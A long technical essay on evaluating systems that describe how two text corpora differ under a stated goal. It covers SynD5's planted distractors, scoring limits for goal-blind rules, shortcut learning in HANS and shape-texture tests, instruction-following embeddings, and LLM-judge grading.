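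Zhong and colleagues also tried to keep GPT-3 from suggesting single-word differences, such as "uses the word 'hey' more often". They chose the texts for each prompt so that no word was much more common on one side. The difference could be at most a quarter of the number of texts taken from each corpus, or about six for 25 texts. This reduces single-word differences in the prompt without changing the corpora.

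The rule would work badly when the distractor is language. With ten texts per side, the limit is 2.5, so a prompt could include at most two of the eight English texts that contain "the". Zhong and colleagues don't say whether they applied the rule to SynD5.

### Measuring salience instead of assuming it

An evaluator can't safely guess which difference will be most obvious to a model. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models write summaries of different lengths and tracked which questions the summaries could still answer. The models were largely consistent in what they kept, but their choices matched human judgements only weakly. Asking the models what was important did not reveal what they would keep either.

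A better way to test whether a distractor is salient is to run the system without a goal and count how often it reports each difference. Zhong and colleagues did run their system this way, replacing the goal with a general request to understand how the corpora differ. As a baseline for the system with a goal, they counted how often this version gave the planted answer, but they did not report how many of its wrong answers named the distractor. The distractor was salient if most of them did, but it had little to do with the errors if most were vague or described some third difference.

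The evaluator should measure availability by counting the proposer's suggestions before the validator ranks them, because the ranking favours separation. Counting the whole list, not just the first suggestion, also helps. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which measures availability in image classifiers, reports that one shortcut can hide another that the network learns later.

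The counts should be separate for each kind of problem, since for a question about topic, language may be a strong distractor and genre a weak one. Three dimensions give six pairings of target and distractor. With three target shares, that makes 18 kinds of problem, and SynD5 has only about 17 problems of each. If the system named the distractor in half of them, the standard error would be about 12 percentage points, so an evaluator would need to draw many more problems from the pool of texts.

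*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* also found that a shortcut's measured availability rises as it becomes more predictive. To separate availability from predictiveness, an evaluator can give the planted and distractor dimensions a share of 1 each, so that any preference must come from availability. The evaluator can then lower the distractor's share until the system reports both differences equally often. Liang's framework for testing search engines already has a similar setting, which controls how much vocabulary from an unrelated topic goes into a document.

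Suppose a system without a goal usually reports language when both shares are 1, but reports language and topic equally often when only six texts in ten are in their corpus's assigned language and the rest are spread over other languages. The greater availability of language then offsets a 0.4 drop in separation. If the system reported topic more often than language when both shares were 1, language would be a poor choice of distractor for it.

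An evaluator who can inspect a model's internal representations can also measure how easy each property is to extract from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) does this by counting the bits needed to send someone the correct labels. Without a classifier, sending the language labels of 1,000 texts, half English and half French, takes 1,000 bits. A small classifier trained on the model's representations of the first few texts can predict the labels of the next few, which then take fewer bits to send. Retraining it as more labels arrive reduces the total further. If language took 50 bits in total and a two-way split by topic took 250, language would be much easier to extract.

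*MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of models used for search, describes this measure as predictive of shortcut use. It also cites earlier work in which the ease of extracting gender from language models predicted gender bias in tasks such as classifying biographies. SynD5's pool is large enough for such a test, with about 7,700 texts in each language and 3,900 on each topic. But a model may represent a property clearly and still not mention it when asked how two corpora differ, so the test can only supplement the counts from runs without a goal.

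## Why a system that ignores the goal should score badly

Zhong and colleagues expect systems that ignore the goal to score badly on SynD5 because of the distractor. Their reasoning is plausible but depends on several assumptions, and a system can score well on SynD5 without reading the goal.

A goal-blind system's output does not depend on the stated goal. If a user asks it how two corpora differ in topic, and then how they differ in language, it gives the same answer both times. If it answers partly at random, the probability of each answer stays the same. Naive Bayes, the word-counting method, is goal-blind because it cannot take a goal as input. A language model can also be goal-blind if the goal in its prompt does not affect its answers.

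A system that ignores the goal can still give good answers when the clearest difference in the data happens to be the relevant one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. "Report the clearest difference" is a shortcut. It would serve the doctor well if the two piles of drug reports differed most clearly in side effects, but it would fail if the clearest difference were that most patients on drug A had written in Spanish.

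SynD5 is meant to expose this shortcut, by the following argument:

1. A goal-blind system reports the strongest difference between the corpora.
2. The strongest difference is the distractor.
3. The grader marks the distractor wrong.
4. Therefore, a goal-blind system scores low.

### How far the premises hold

A system that ignores the goal won't necessarily report the strongest difference, because its answer could depend on anything except the goal. For example, a language model might describe what texts are about whenever someone asks it to compare them, no matter how obvious the other differences are.

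The premise fits the D5 system best when it runs with a validator, although the proposer must still have suggested the distractor. Some evidence from image recognition also suggests that networks tend to favor stronger signals. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The experimenters replaced the background texture with white and then gradually restored it. The network's preference for texture rose linearly as the texture signal got stronger.

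The distractor has the largest separation of any difference in only about two-thirds of the problems, and it ties with the target in the rest.

The safest premise is that the grader marks the distractor wrong. The grader is a language model that compares the system's answer with the planted one, and "is in English" clearly doesn't mean "is sports-related". But a system could hedge by answering "is an English text about sports".

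Models do sometimes hedge by giving more than one answer. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed models the name of a colour printed in a different colour, such as "BLUE" in red ink, and asked what colour the word was. One model, BLIP-2, named both colours for 31% of the conflicting images. If a benchmark accepted such answers, a system that ignores the goal could list every difference it found and get nearly full marks. The simplest way to prevent this is to allow only one property per answer.

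Even if all three premises were true, a low score would not show that a system had ignored the goal. The system might have looked for a difference in topic and failed to find one that only six texts in ten share. A high score is not evidence that a system used the goal if a rule that ignores the goal can achieve the same score.

### What goal-blind rules would score

We can work out what several rules that ignore the goal would score on SynD5, assuming that a system finds both planted differences, reports one of them in perfect wording, and is graded without error. The target's share s is 0.6, 0.8 or 1, each in a third of the problems, and the distractor's share is always 1.

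A system that reports the stronger difference is always wrong when s is 0.6 or 0.8. When s is 1, the two differences tie, and the system is right half the time because SynD5 assigns the roles of target and distractor at random. Its expected score is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%. A real system would do worse, because it would sometimes miss a difference or describe it badly.

| Goal-blind rule | Score when s is 0.6 or 0.8 | Score when s is 1 | Overall |
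|---|---|---|---|
| Report the stronger difference | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 (17%) |
| Always describe the topic | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 (33%) |
| Pick one of the two at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Report the weaker difference | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 (83%) |

A system that always describes the topic is right in the third of problems where topic is the target. That is twice the score of a system that reports the stronger difference. A system that chooses between the two planted differences at random scores 50%.

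The best goal-blind rule is to report the weaker difference. It is always right when s is below 1, because the distractor is then always stronger. No goal-blind rule can beat 5/6, because the texts of a tied problem don't indicate which difference the goal asks about.

A system could follow this rule without much difficulty by sorting the twenty texts by topic, genre and language, setting aside the dimension that separates the corpora completely, and reporting the next clearest difference. This will nearly always work if the planted difference has a validity of at least 0.6, because a gap that large would arise by chance in the third dimension in fewer than one problem in 200. The rule would be less reliable if the validity at s = 0.6 were only 0.2.

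The 5/6 limit assumes that the system has no other hint about the goal. Some SynD5 problems include example answers that would give such a hint, but Zhong and colleagues left the examples out of their tests because they wanted to know whether the models understood the goal itself.

### What happens once systems are tuned

In 2023, the score of 5/6 was mostly a theoretical problem. A language model that has never seen the benchmark has no obvious reason to favor the less noticeable difference, and the best system Zhong and colleagues tested was right only 27% of the time.

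The problem becomes serious when developers train a system on problems made by the same recipe, or try many prompts and keep the highest-scoring one. A system that ignores the goal can raise its expected score from 17% to 83% by switching from the stronger difference to the weaker one. Learning to read the goal adds only the last 17 points. A tuned system that scores 80% may therefore ignore the goal just as much as one that scores 15%.

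A system that had learned to avoid the clearest difference would also be worse for many users than the one it replaced. If most patients on drug A mentioned paranoia and almost none on drug B did, the doctor would want to hear about it, but the system would report something rarer.

An evaluator can check for this without changing SynD5 by reporting the score on the roughly 100 tied problems separately. A goal-blind system's expected score there is at most 50%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A system that scored 95% when s was below 1 but 50% on the ties would almost certainly be choosing by strength.

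### Word overlap and the opposite mistake

Training against a shortcut has produced this kind of reversal before. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer". A model can get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But under the same assumption, it would wrongly conclude that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors".

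The models had learned from MNLI, a large collection of labeled sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in it that supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. They therefore built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs that target this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

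All four models were almost always right when the rules worked. When the rules failed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, was wrong on every pair that swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but their accuracy was about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so word overlap does not explain their mistakes.

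McCoy and colleagues then added HANS-like examples to the training data, and most of the models did very well. But when the researchers left out some types of example, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut. In one experiment, the added data included passive sentences that did not imply the second sentence, but none that did. BERT then scored 0% on passive sentences that did imply the second sentence, such as the one about the lawyer and the actor. It had probably learned that a passive sentence never implies the second sentence.

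HANS can detect this reversal because it is balanced. A model that always answers "implies" scores 50%, and so does one that never gives that answer. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that, for each of the three rules, models that did better on the pairs where the rule fails tended to do worse on those where it works. Some of the apparent progress on the difficult half may therefore come from answering "implies" less often overall, which is another reason to look at both halves.

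Small models still use the word-overlap shortcut. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that BERT models with similar scores on ordinary test data scored anywhere from 5% to 55% on the overlap pairs where the rule fails. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training averaged about 10% on such pairs. A method that finds shortcuts and trains against them raised this to 54% and lowered the score on ordinary test data by about one percentage point.

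Larger models do much better. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports the trend in its title. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on six sets of sentence pairs built around the same three rules. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was right on at least 95% of the pairs in four sets, and on 73.5% and 80% in the other two.

### Shape against texture

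A second well-known test, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and image classifiers assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on a large set of labelled photographs (ImageNet), chose it 22% of the time.

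Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same type of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The network could evidently learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs had done little to encourage this.

Later work has questioned whether the original pictures compared shape and texture fairly. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture also filled the background, which made it the stronger signal. Instead, they removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden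 Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images did.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that even people had trouble recognising many of the textures. They also object to scoring by ratio. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%, although the first rarely identifies either.

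The dispute continues: *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again found that standard networks favour texture, but it also used pictures with conflicting cues. For SynD5, this means that a system's choice between two differences depends on how strong and how recognisable each one is. Before attributing a wrong answer to the distractor, an evaluator should check that the system can find the target when there is no distractor.

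### When the instruction decides which answer is right

In HANS, the correct rule never changes. Whether one sentence implies another depends on what they mean, so a model can learn never to rely on word overlap. The picture test had no official right answer, and its instructions said so, but researchers have generally treated shape as the cue a network should use. In SynD5, the correct cue depends on the user's goal. Language is the distractor in one problem and the target in another, so a system that learned always to ignore language would fail whenever the user asked about it.

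In SynD5, however, the target is never stronger than the distractor, which is why reporting the weaker difference works so well.

Some experiments with pictures come closer to SynD5 because they vary the instruction. Geirhos and colleagues asked ten people to ignore the shapes in pictures and choose the texture, but the participants still showed a substantial preference for shape. They knew the goal and had trouble following it, so their wrong answers were not a sign of goal-blindness.

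Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the same pictures to models that accept both images and text. Changing only the prompt moved the share of shape answers between 49% and 72%. The models did not ignore the goal, then, but the prompt was far from determining their answers. Prompts that asked for texture often had more effect than those that asked for shape.

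The coloured-word test that Teker and colleagues used is the Stroop task from psychology. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes it as a test of whether someone can suppress an automatic response in favour of the one the goal calls for. SynD5 requires something similar of a system that detects the language first.

The wording of the instruction strongly affects results in this test. When Teker and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, to ignore the written word and name only the ink colour, it was right for 31% of the conflicting images. A shorter instruction that did not mention ignoring the word raised this to 60%, and accuracy with other wordings ranged from 24% to 97%. An evaluator who tried only one wording might have concluded that the model ignored its instructions, or that it followed them almost perfectly. Larger models may be less sensitive,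 but a benchmark should still state each goal in several ways.

### Repairing the design

The most direct fix is to randomise which difference is stronger. The evaluator can draw the distractor's share from 0.6, 0.8 and 1, as with the target's share, but independently of it. Each pair of corpora is then equally likely to come with a question about topic or one about language. A system that ignores the goal gives the same answer to both questions, and that answer can be right for only one, so the system cannot score more than 50% on average, whether it picks strong differences, weak ones or a particular dimension. If the evaluator planted differences in all three of SynD5's dimensions, the limit would fall to 33%.

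This repair raises the score of a system that reports the stronger difference from 17% to 50%, because the stronger difference is now sometimes the right answer. The evaluator can still identify such a system by scoring the problems in separate groups, as McCoy and colleagues did with the two halves of HANS. A system that follows strength will be right when the target is stronger and wrong when it is weaker. One that has learned the opposite rule will show the opposite pattern, while a system that uses the goal should do reasonably well in both groups.

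Another fix is to include pairs with no distractor. The evaluator plants a difference in topic and lets genre and language vary at random in both corpora. These pairs show whether the system can find the target at all. Geirhos and colleagues made a similar check before combining their pictures, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks had recognised separately. Pairs with no distractor also catch a system that always skips the clearest difference, because in these pairs the clearest difference is the correct answer.

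But such pairs don't prevent gaming on their own. Suppose 40% of the problems have no distractor and the rest follow SynD5's recipe. Always reporting the clearest difference would score 50%, and so would always reporting the second clearest. But a system could count the clear differences, report the weaker one if there are two, and otherwise report the only one. That rule would score 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 = 90%, which is more than any goal-blind rule can score on the original benchmark.

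The strictest fix is to ask about the same pair twice, with a different goal each time, and give credit only if both answers are right. For the corpora about athletes and celebrities, the evaluator would ask once about topic and once about language. A system that gives the same answer to both questions always scores zero. One that picks a difference at random each time gets both right in a quarter of cases, and no system that ignores the goal can do better. Wang and colleagues used the same principle in SynGoalEx, a synthetic benchmark for sorting texts into groups.

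Asking both questions also makes the errors easier to interpret. If a system gets the language question right but answers the topic question with "is in English", it is probably following the strongest difference. If it gets the topic question right but answers the language question with "is about a sports team recruiting athletes", it has probably learned to avoid the strongest difference.

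## Changing the goal while keeping the texts

If an evaluator asks two questions about the same texts, any difference between the answers must come from the goal or from chance. Repeating one of the questions shows how much the answers vary by chance.

The goals must have different correct answers, so that a system that ignores the goal can be right for only one of them. *CIM-Embed* (2026), which groups products by their pictures and descriptions, notes that two instructions calling for the same grouping can show how well a system groups products, but not that it changes the grouping when asked. It also requires the same objects and clustering settings under both instructions. Its own tasks may draw on different pools of products, so it does not present its current results as evidence of exact switching.

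### SynGoalEx

In *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, Wang and colleagues built SynGoalEx for a task slightly different from D5's. The system being tested receives one collection of texts, a goal such as "cluster by language" and the number of groups wanted. It must sort the texts into groups and describe each group.

The texts vary in three ways:

- **Topic:** sports that improve your health, a newly announced anime, a technology company's groundbreaking paper, or how to be more productive.
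- **Style:** Twitter post, screenplay, rap or poem.
- **Language:** English, French, German or Spanish.

The four topics, four languages and four styles make 64 combinations, with 16 texts each, or 1,024 in all. Each topic has 256 texts, 64 in each language and 64 in each style, so you can't predict a text's language from its topic any better than by chance.

GPT-4 first wrote 40 short news items in English on each topic and was told not to use the words that name the topic. Claude then rewrote items in the required style and language. The 256 texts on a topic come from 40 items, so each item appears in about six versions on average. A French rap and a German screenplay about the same anime will share names and events, which makes topic easier to detect than it would be in unrelated texts.

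All three dimensions in SynGoalEx separate their groups completely. The two that the goal leaves out act as distractors, whereas SynD5 has a planted distractor. The rule "report the weaker difference" could score 83% on SynD5, but it doesn't help on SynGoalEx because no dimension is designed to be weaker than the others.

### Scoring a grouping

Wang and colleagues score the groups with macro F1. Suppose a system has to sort eight texts by language, four in French and four in English. It puts all the French texts and one English text in group X, and the other three English texts in group Y.

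The evaluator pairs each group with a language so that as many texts as possible are in the right place. Here X goes with French and Y with English. The F1 score of a pair is twice the number of texts they share, divided by the sum of their sizes:

- French: 2 × 4 / (5 + 4) = 0.89
- English: 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86

Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, about 87%.

Now suppose that half the texts in each language are about anime and half about productivity, and the system sorts them perfectly by topic. Each group then has two French and two English texts, and the score for sorting by language is 2 × 2 / (4 + 4), or 50%. With the four groups of SynGoalEx, a perfect sort by the wrong dimension scores 25%. Random sorting scores slightly more, about 27%, because the evaluator picks the most favourable pairing after seeing the groups.

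A goal-blind system that sorts perfectly by topic would therefore score 100%, 25% and 25% on the three goals, an average of 50%. It could score slightly higher by, for example, pairing anime with French and rap, pairing the other values in the same way, and putting each text in the group that matches most of its properties. One text in 16 would then match its group on all three properties, nine in 16 on two and six in 16 on one. That is an average of 27/16 matches out of 3, or about 56%, and no goal-blind system that forms four equal groups can score higher.

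### Results by goal

Wang and colleagues' method, Propose-Assign-Select (PAS), works much like the D5 system, with GPT-3.5 as the proposer and Flan-T5 as the validator. An optimiser then picks the four descriptions that together come closest to covering each text exactly once. As in D5, only the proposer receives the goal.

They compared it with three other methods. Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA) is an older technique that groups texts by the words they tend to share. E5 and Instructor are embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A standard algorithm then groups the lists. Of the three methods, only Instructor can be given the goal, through a written instruction.

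| Method | Receives the goal | Topic | Language | Style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | no | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| LDA | no | 28 | 83 | 25 | 45 |
| E5 | no | 96 | 27 | 27 | 50 |
| Instructor | yes | 77 | 25 | 25 | 42 |
| PAS | yes | 98 | 97 | 31 | 75 |

Only PAS beats the 56% limit. Instructor received the goal each time, but its scores for language and style are what we would expect if it had sorted by something else. Wang and colleagues conclude that Instructor has a built-in tendency to cluster by topic.

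This would not have shown up on a benchmark that tested only topic, where E5 would have looked almost as good as PAS, at 96% against 98%. On AG News, a standard set of news articles on four topics, E5, Instructor and PAS all scored between 84% and 87%. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia-style articles in 14 classes, Instructor beat PAS by 82% to 71%.

A benchmark with language as its only goal would have been misleading in another way, because LDA scored 83% without receiving any goal. Like Naive Bayes, LDA relies on individual words, which reveal a difference in language before other differences.

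### Why style was hard

PAS scored only 31% on style. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and Flan-T5 with GPT-3.5, the style score rose to 45%, still less than half of PAS's scores on the other two goals. Rewording the prompts made little difference, with style scores of 28% and 29%.

The descriptions help explain the result. In one run with the weaker models, the four "writing styles" were health and wellness advice, news article, instructional text and artistic description. The first is a topic, and "news article" fits what the texts were before Claude rewrote them. PAS changed its answer when the goal changed and phrased every description as a style, but it did not find the styles in the answer key.

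The optimiser may have made this worse, because it selects descriptions that divide the texts cleanly and does not take the goal into account. If the suggestions include a topic labelled as a style, the optimiser is likely to select it.

With the stronger models, the descriptions included "narrative or storytelling", which suits screenplays, and "using rhymes and rhythm", which suits rap, but poems often rhyme too. A group with all 256 raps and all 256 poems would score 67% for rap and leave the poems without a group of their own. Another style description mentioned the use of foreign language, which belongs to the language dimension.

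These errors look more like trouble recognising style than a failure to follow the goal, but the experiment can't show which it was. The upgrade replaced both models at once, so we don't know whether better suggestions or better checking produced the gain. The style labels may also be unreliable. Scores of 97% and 98% show that nearly all the texts have the intended language and topic, but no similar check confirms that Claude's raps, poems and screenplays were clearly different in all four languages.

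One way to find out is to give the checking model the correct descriptions, such as "is a rap", instead of suggested ones. Wang and colleagues did this for topics in DBpedia but did not report the same test for style. Flan-T5 recognised 99% of the articles about athletes but only 26% of those about artists, so even a system that proposed "is about an artist" would have missed most of the articles about artists.

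### Newspaper articles sorted by topic and place

Wang and colleagues also changed the goal on a set of New York Times articles, which the system had to sort once into nine topics and once into ten locations. Zhong and colleagues later used the same articles for the second version of SynD5.

| Method | Topic | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 14 | 13 |
| LDA | 51 | 40 |
| E5 | 67 | 55 |
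| Instructor | 69 | 54 |
| PAS | 70 | 76 |

The pattern is the same as in SynGoalEx but much weaker. PAS leads by 21 points on location and one point on topic. Instructor again does no better than E5, which receives no instruction.

E5's score of 55% for location is high for a system with no access to the goal. If the groups were equal in size and topic were independent of location, such a system could average at most about 55% over the two goals, but E5 averages 61%. This is probably because some topics are more common in news from certain places, so a group of articles on one topic is also partly a group from one place. This overlap in real articles makes a fairly good score on both goals weaker evidence that a system uses the goal.

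### Embeddings that take instructions

Embedding models need much less computation on large collections than a language model that checks every text against every description, so researchers have since tried to make them follow instructions better. In *Answer is All You Need*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed tests that keep the texts the same and change the instruction.

One of the tests, IntentEmotion, uses messages from bank customers. Suppose message 1 is a cheerful question about exchange rates, message 2 is an angry question about exchange rates and message 3 is a cheerful question about a lost card. Message 1 should be closer to message 2 if the instruction is to compare what the customers want, and closer to message 3 if the instruction is to compare how they feel.

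A model that ignores the instruction gets exactly one of the two questions right for each set of messages. If its accuracy on intent is a, its accuracy on emotion is 1 − a. Peng and colleagues combine the two accuracies with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. For this model, the harmonic mean is 2a(1 − a), which is at most 50%.

E5, again without an instruction, scored 30%, which means it followed one criterion about 81% of the time and the other about 19%. Instructor's higher score of 48% doesn't necessarily mean it followed the instruction, because a model that ignored the instruction and had no preference between intent and emotion would score 50%.

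Peng and colleagues' own model, InBedder, treats the instruction as a question about the text. They trained language models to give very short answers to such questions, and they take the embedding from the model's internal state as it begins to answer. The largest version, built on Llama 2, scored 90% on IntentEmotion. On the New York Times articles it scored 65, compared with 50 for both E5 and Instructor. These scores combine topic and location. They are V-measures, which are 100 for a perfect grouping and close to 0 for an unrelated one, so they are not comparable with the F1 scores above.

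An output can also change in the wrong direction. In another of their tests, each pair of sentences comes with two questions. Both sentences give the same answer to the first question and different answers to the second, so their embeddings should be more alike for the first. A model that ignores the questions has a correlation of exactly 0 with the correct answers. Instructor's correlation was −0.15, so its embeddings did change with the question, but on the whole in the wrong direction. InBedder's was only 0.22.

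Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, adapt existing embeddings to an instruction. GPT-4o-mini summarises a sample of 3,000 texts according to the instruction, and the system turns the summaries into labels. It then trains a linear transformation that brings texts with the same label closer together. With BGE, a general-purpose embedding model, this raised the New York Times score from 56 to 76 and the IntentEmotion score from 43% to 97%.

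By 2026, an embedding model could follow some changes of goal almost perfectly. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open model trained with instructions. The paper adds the success rates for intent and emotion, so a model scores 100 if it ignores the question and 200 if it always follows it. Qwen3-Embedding scored 190. On the New York Times articles, instructions raised its score from 56 to 68. But on the sentence pairs its correlation was −0.02, no better than ignoring the question. Luo and Chatziafratis suspect that training with one instruction for a whole task teaches a model to shift all its embeddings together rather than pick out the words relevant to a particular question.

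All these scores depend on how the evaluator words the instruction. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) argues that this sensitivity undermines the evaluation of embedding models.

### Information that is present but unused

Luo and Chatziafratis also tested whether embedding models fail to sort articles by location because their embeddings lack that information. They trained a simple classifier to predict the location of each New York Times article from its embedding. The classifier was right 94 to 96% of the time for all five models they tested without instructions, so the embeddings contained the location even though they did not group the articles by it.

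They then changed how the models weighted the words. A language model reads the article and the question, and their method records how much attention it gives each word just before it answers. The embedding model, which does not receive the question, then gives more weight to the same words. The classifier's accuracy stayed within one point, while the V-measure for location rose by 15 to 27 points, so the models could already recognize the location but had made too little use of it.

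Style seems to involve both problems. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) assembles 96 datasets to test how well embeddings capture style. In the clustering tests, the general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding-8B had an average V-measure of only 3, and E5 had 11. The best style-specific model reached 26, so specialised training helps, but scores are still low.

Rivera Soto and colleagues also divided each linguistic feature into five levels and trained classifiers to predict the level from the embeddings. The classifier for Qwen3-Embedding-8B was right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 58% for the best model. The Qwen3 embeddings therefore contain some information about style that has almost no effect on how they group texts.

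Most of these datasets cover the styles of individual authors, which are much harder to tell apart than a rap and a screenplay. In a small test of finding other texts by the same author, even the recent GPT-5.2 ranked a correct text first only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for a far smaller model trained on authorship. PAS scored 45% on style with 2023 models, and current models should do much better on SynGoalEx's four styles.

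Some newer clustering methods give the language model a larger role. According to *ClusterFusion* (2025), most earlier methods that use language models still group texts mainly by their embeddings and use the language model only to improve the inputs or adjust the boundaries. ClusterFusion has the language model define the groups and assign the texts to them. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) divides this work among several language-model agents and gives all of them, not just a proposer, the user's description of the desired grouping.

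## Judging a free-text answer against the planted one

Suppose the planted answer is "is sports-related" and a system replies "discusses athletes being recruited". The reply concerns the right dimension and points to the right corpus, but is narrower than the planted answer. Someone has to decide whether it counts as correct, and scores on SynD5 depend heavily on that decision.

### Asking a model whether two answers mean the same

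Zhong and colleagues left the decision to Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023. Their prompt shows the model two descriptions, asks whether they are similar in meaning, and allows three replies: yes, related or no. It includes six examples, shortened here:

| One description | The other | Label |
|---|---|---|
| protecting the environment | environmental protection and sustainability | yes |
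| German | Deutsch | yes |
| relations between political figures | international diplomacy | related |
| sports | a sports team recruiting new members | related |
| Korean | archaic and poetic diction | no |
| Korean | Japanese | no |

Only "yes" counted as correct in the main results. By the fourth example, then, "discusses athletes being recruited" would be wrong.

This rule can be harsh. The paper's main text uses "is sports-related" as an illustration, but the topic on SynD5's actual list is a sports team recruiting athletes. A system that answered "is about sports" would be graded "related" and get no credit, even though its answer would pick out exactly the right texts unless another of the 14 topics also involves sport.

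### Strict and lenient scoring

Zhong and colleagues checked their results in two ways. First, they replaced Claude as judge with text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 they also used as a proposer. Separately, they kept Claude as judge but counted "related" answers as correct. The table shows the system's accuracy with GPT-4 as its proposer.

| Version of the system | Claude, "yes" only | text-davinci-003, "yes" only | Claude, "yes" or "related" |
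|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and validator | 27% | 23% | 53% |
| Validator, no goal | 15% | 9% | 43% |
| Goal, no validator | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| Neither | 5% | 2% | 24% |

Changing the judge lowered every score but did not change their order. Text-davinci-003 showed no sign of favouring its own answers. When it was both proposer and judge, accuracy with the goal and validator was 6%, compared with 12% when Claude was the judge.

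Lenient scoring made more of a difference. With a validator, the benefit of the goal shrank from 12 points to 10, and both scores moved closer to 50%, where sampling noise is greatest. If we treat the runs as independent, the gap fell from about 3.6 standard errors to 2.5. Without a validator, the benefit shrank from 3 points to zero. This last comparison is an exception to Zhong and colleagues' claim that their conclusions hold under both checks, but 300 problems are too few to measure such a small effect reliably.

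Subtracting the strict scores from the lenient ones gives the share of answers that were related but not equivalent to the planted one. With a validator, this share was 26% when the system had the goal and 28% when it did not. Without a validator, the figures were 16% and 19%. Because these near misses were about as common with the goal as without it, counting them raises the scores in both conditions by about the same amount. This is probably because a model that compares two sets of texts often says something about their content. "Describes people chasing success" might pass as related to recruiting athletes, even from a system that never saw the goal.

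Later studies often give 1 point for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. On this scale, GPT-4 with a validator would score 0.40 with the goal and 0.29 without it. But an average of 0.75 could mean that three-quarters of the answers were exact and the rest unrelated, or that half were exact and half related. Jiang and colleagues, using GPT-5 as the judge, report averages of 0.75 for differences in film genre and 0.8 for differences in tone. Some of their method's answers named the difference outright, such as the action genre. Others were less direct, such as one that described question-and-answer transitions in educational content for an "organized" tone. Reporting the share of answers given each score would show how common each kind was.

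### Comparing where two answers are true

Another way to compare two descriptions is to check which texts each one fits. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, have a model check the system's description against each text in a collection, then compare the results with the known labels. They summarise the overlap with F1, the measure used for SynGoalEx.

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 fresh texts and finds that 100 are about sports and that 25 of those discuss recruiting athletes. The F1 score between "is sports-related" and "discusses athletes being recruited" is 2 × 25 / (100 + 25) = 0.4. If all 100 sports texts discussed recruiting, the two descriptions would fit the same texts and the score would be 1, even though their wording differs.

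Descriptions that sound alike can also fit different texts. "Is about inspecting farm produce" and "is about lending money to farmers" both concern agriculture, but if no text covers both subjects, their F1 score is 0. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) includes a similar case, using summaries of bills in the US Congress. The planted answer was agricultural food inspection and safety, and the system's answer was agriculture-related financial assistance. The judge, GPT-4.1, gave the system's answer 0.5, although few bills are likely to fit both descriptions. Its prompt contained the same six examples as SynD5's, plus one more.

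Zhong, Wang and colleagues report both measures for descriptions of encyclopedia articles from DBpedia:

| Planted topic | System's topic | Wording score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| athlete | sports | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| politics | a political figure | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| company | business and industry | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| plant | a specific species of plant or animal | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| artist | music | 0.5 | 0.37 |
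| film | film | 1 | 0.91 |

The first five pairs have the same wording score, but their F1 scores range from 0.37 to 0.98. "A specific species of plant or animal" fits about twice as many articles as "plant", so its F1 score would be about 0.67 even if it covered every plant article (the difference from 0.68 is due to rounding).

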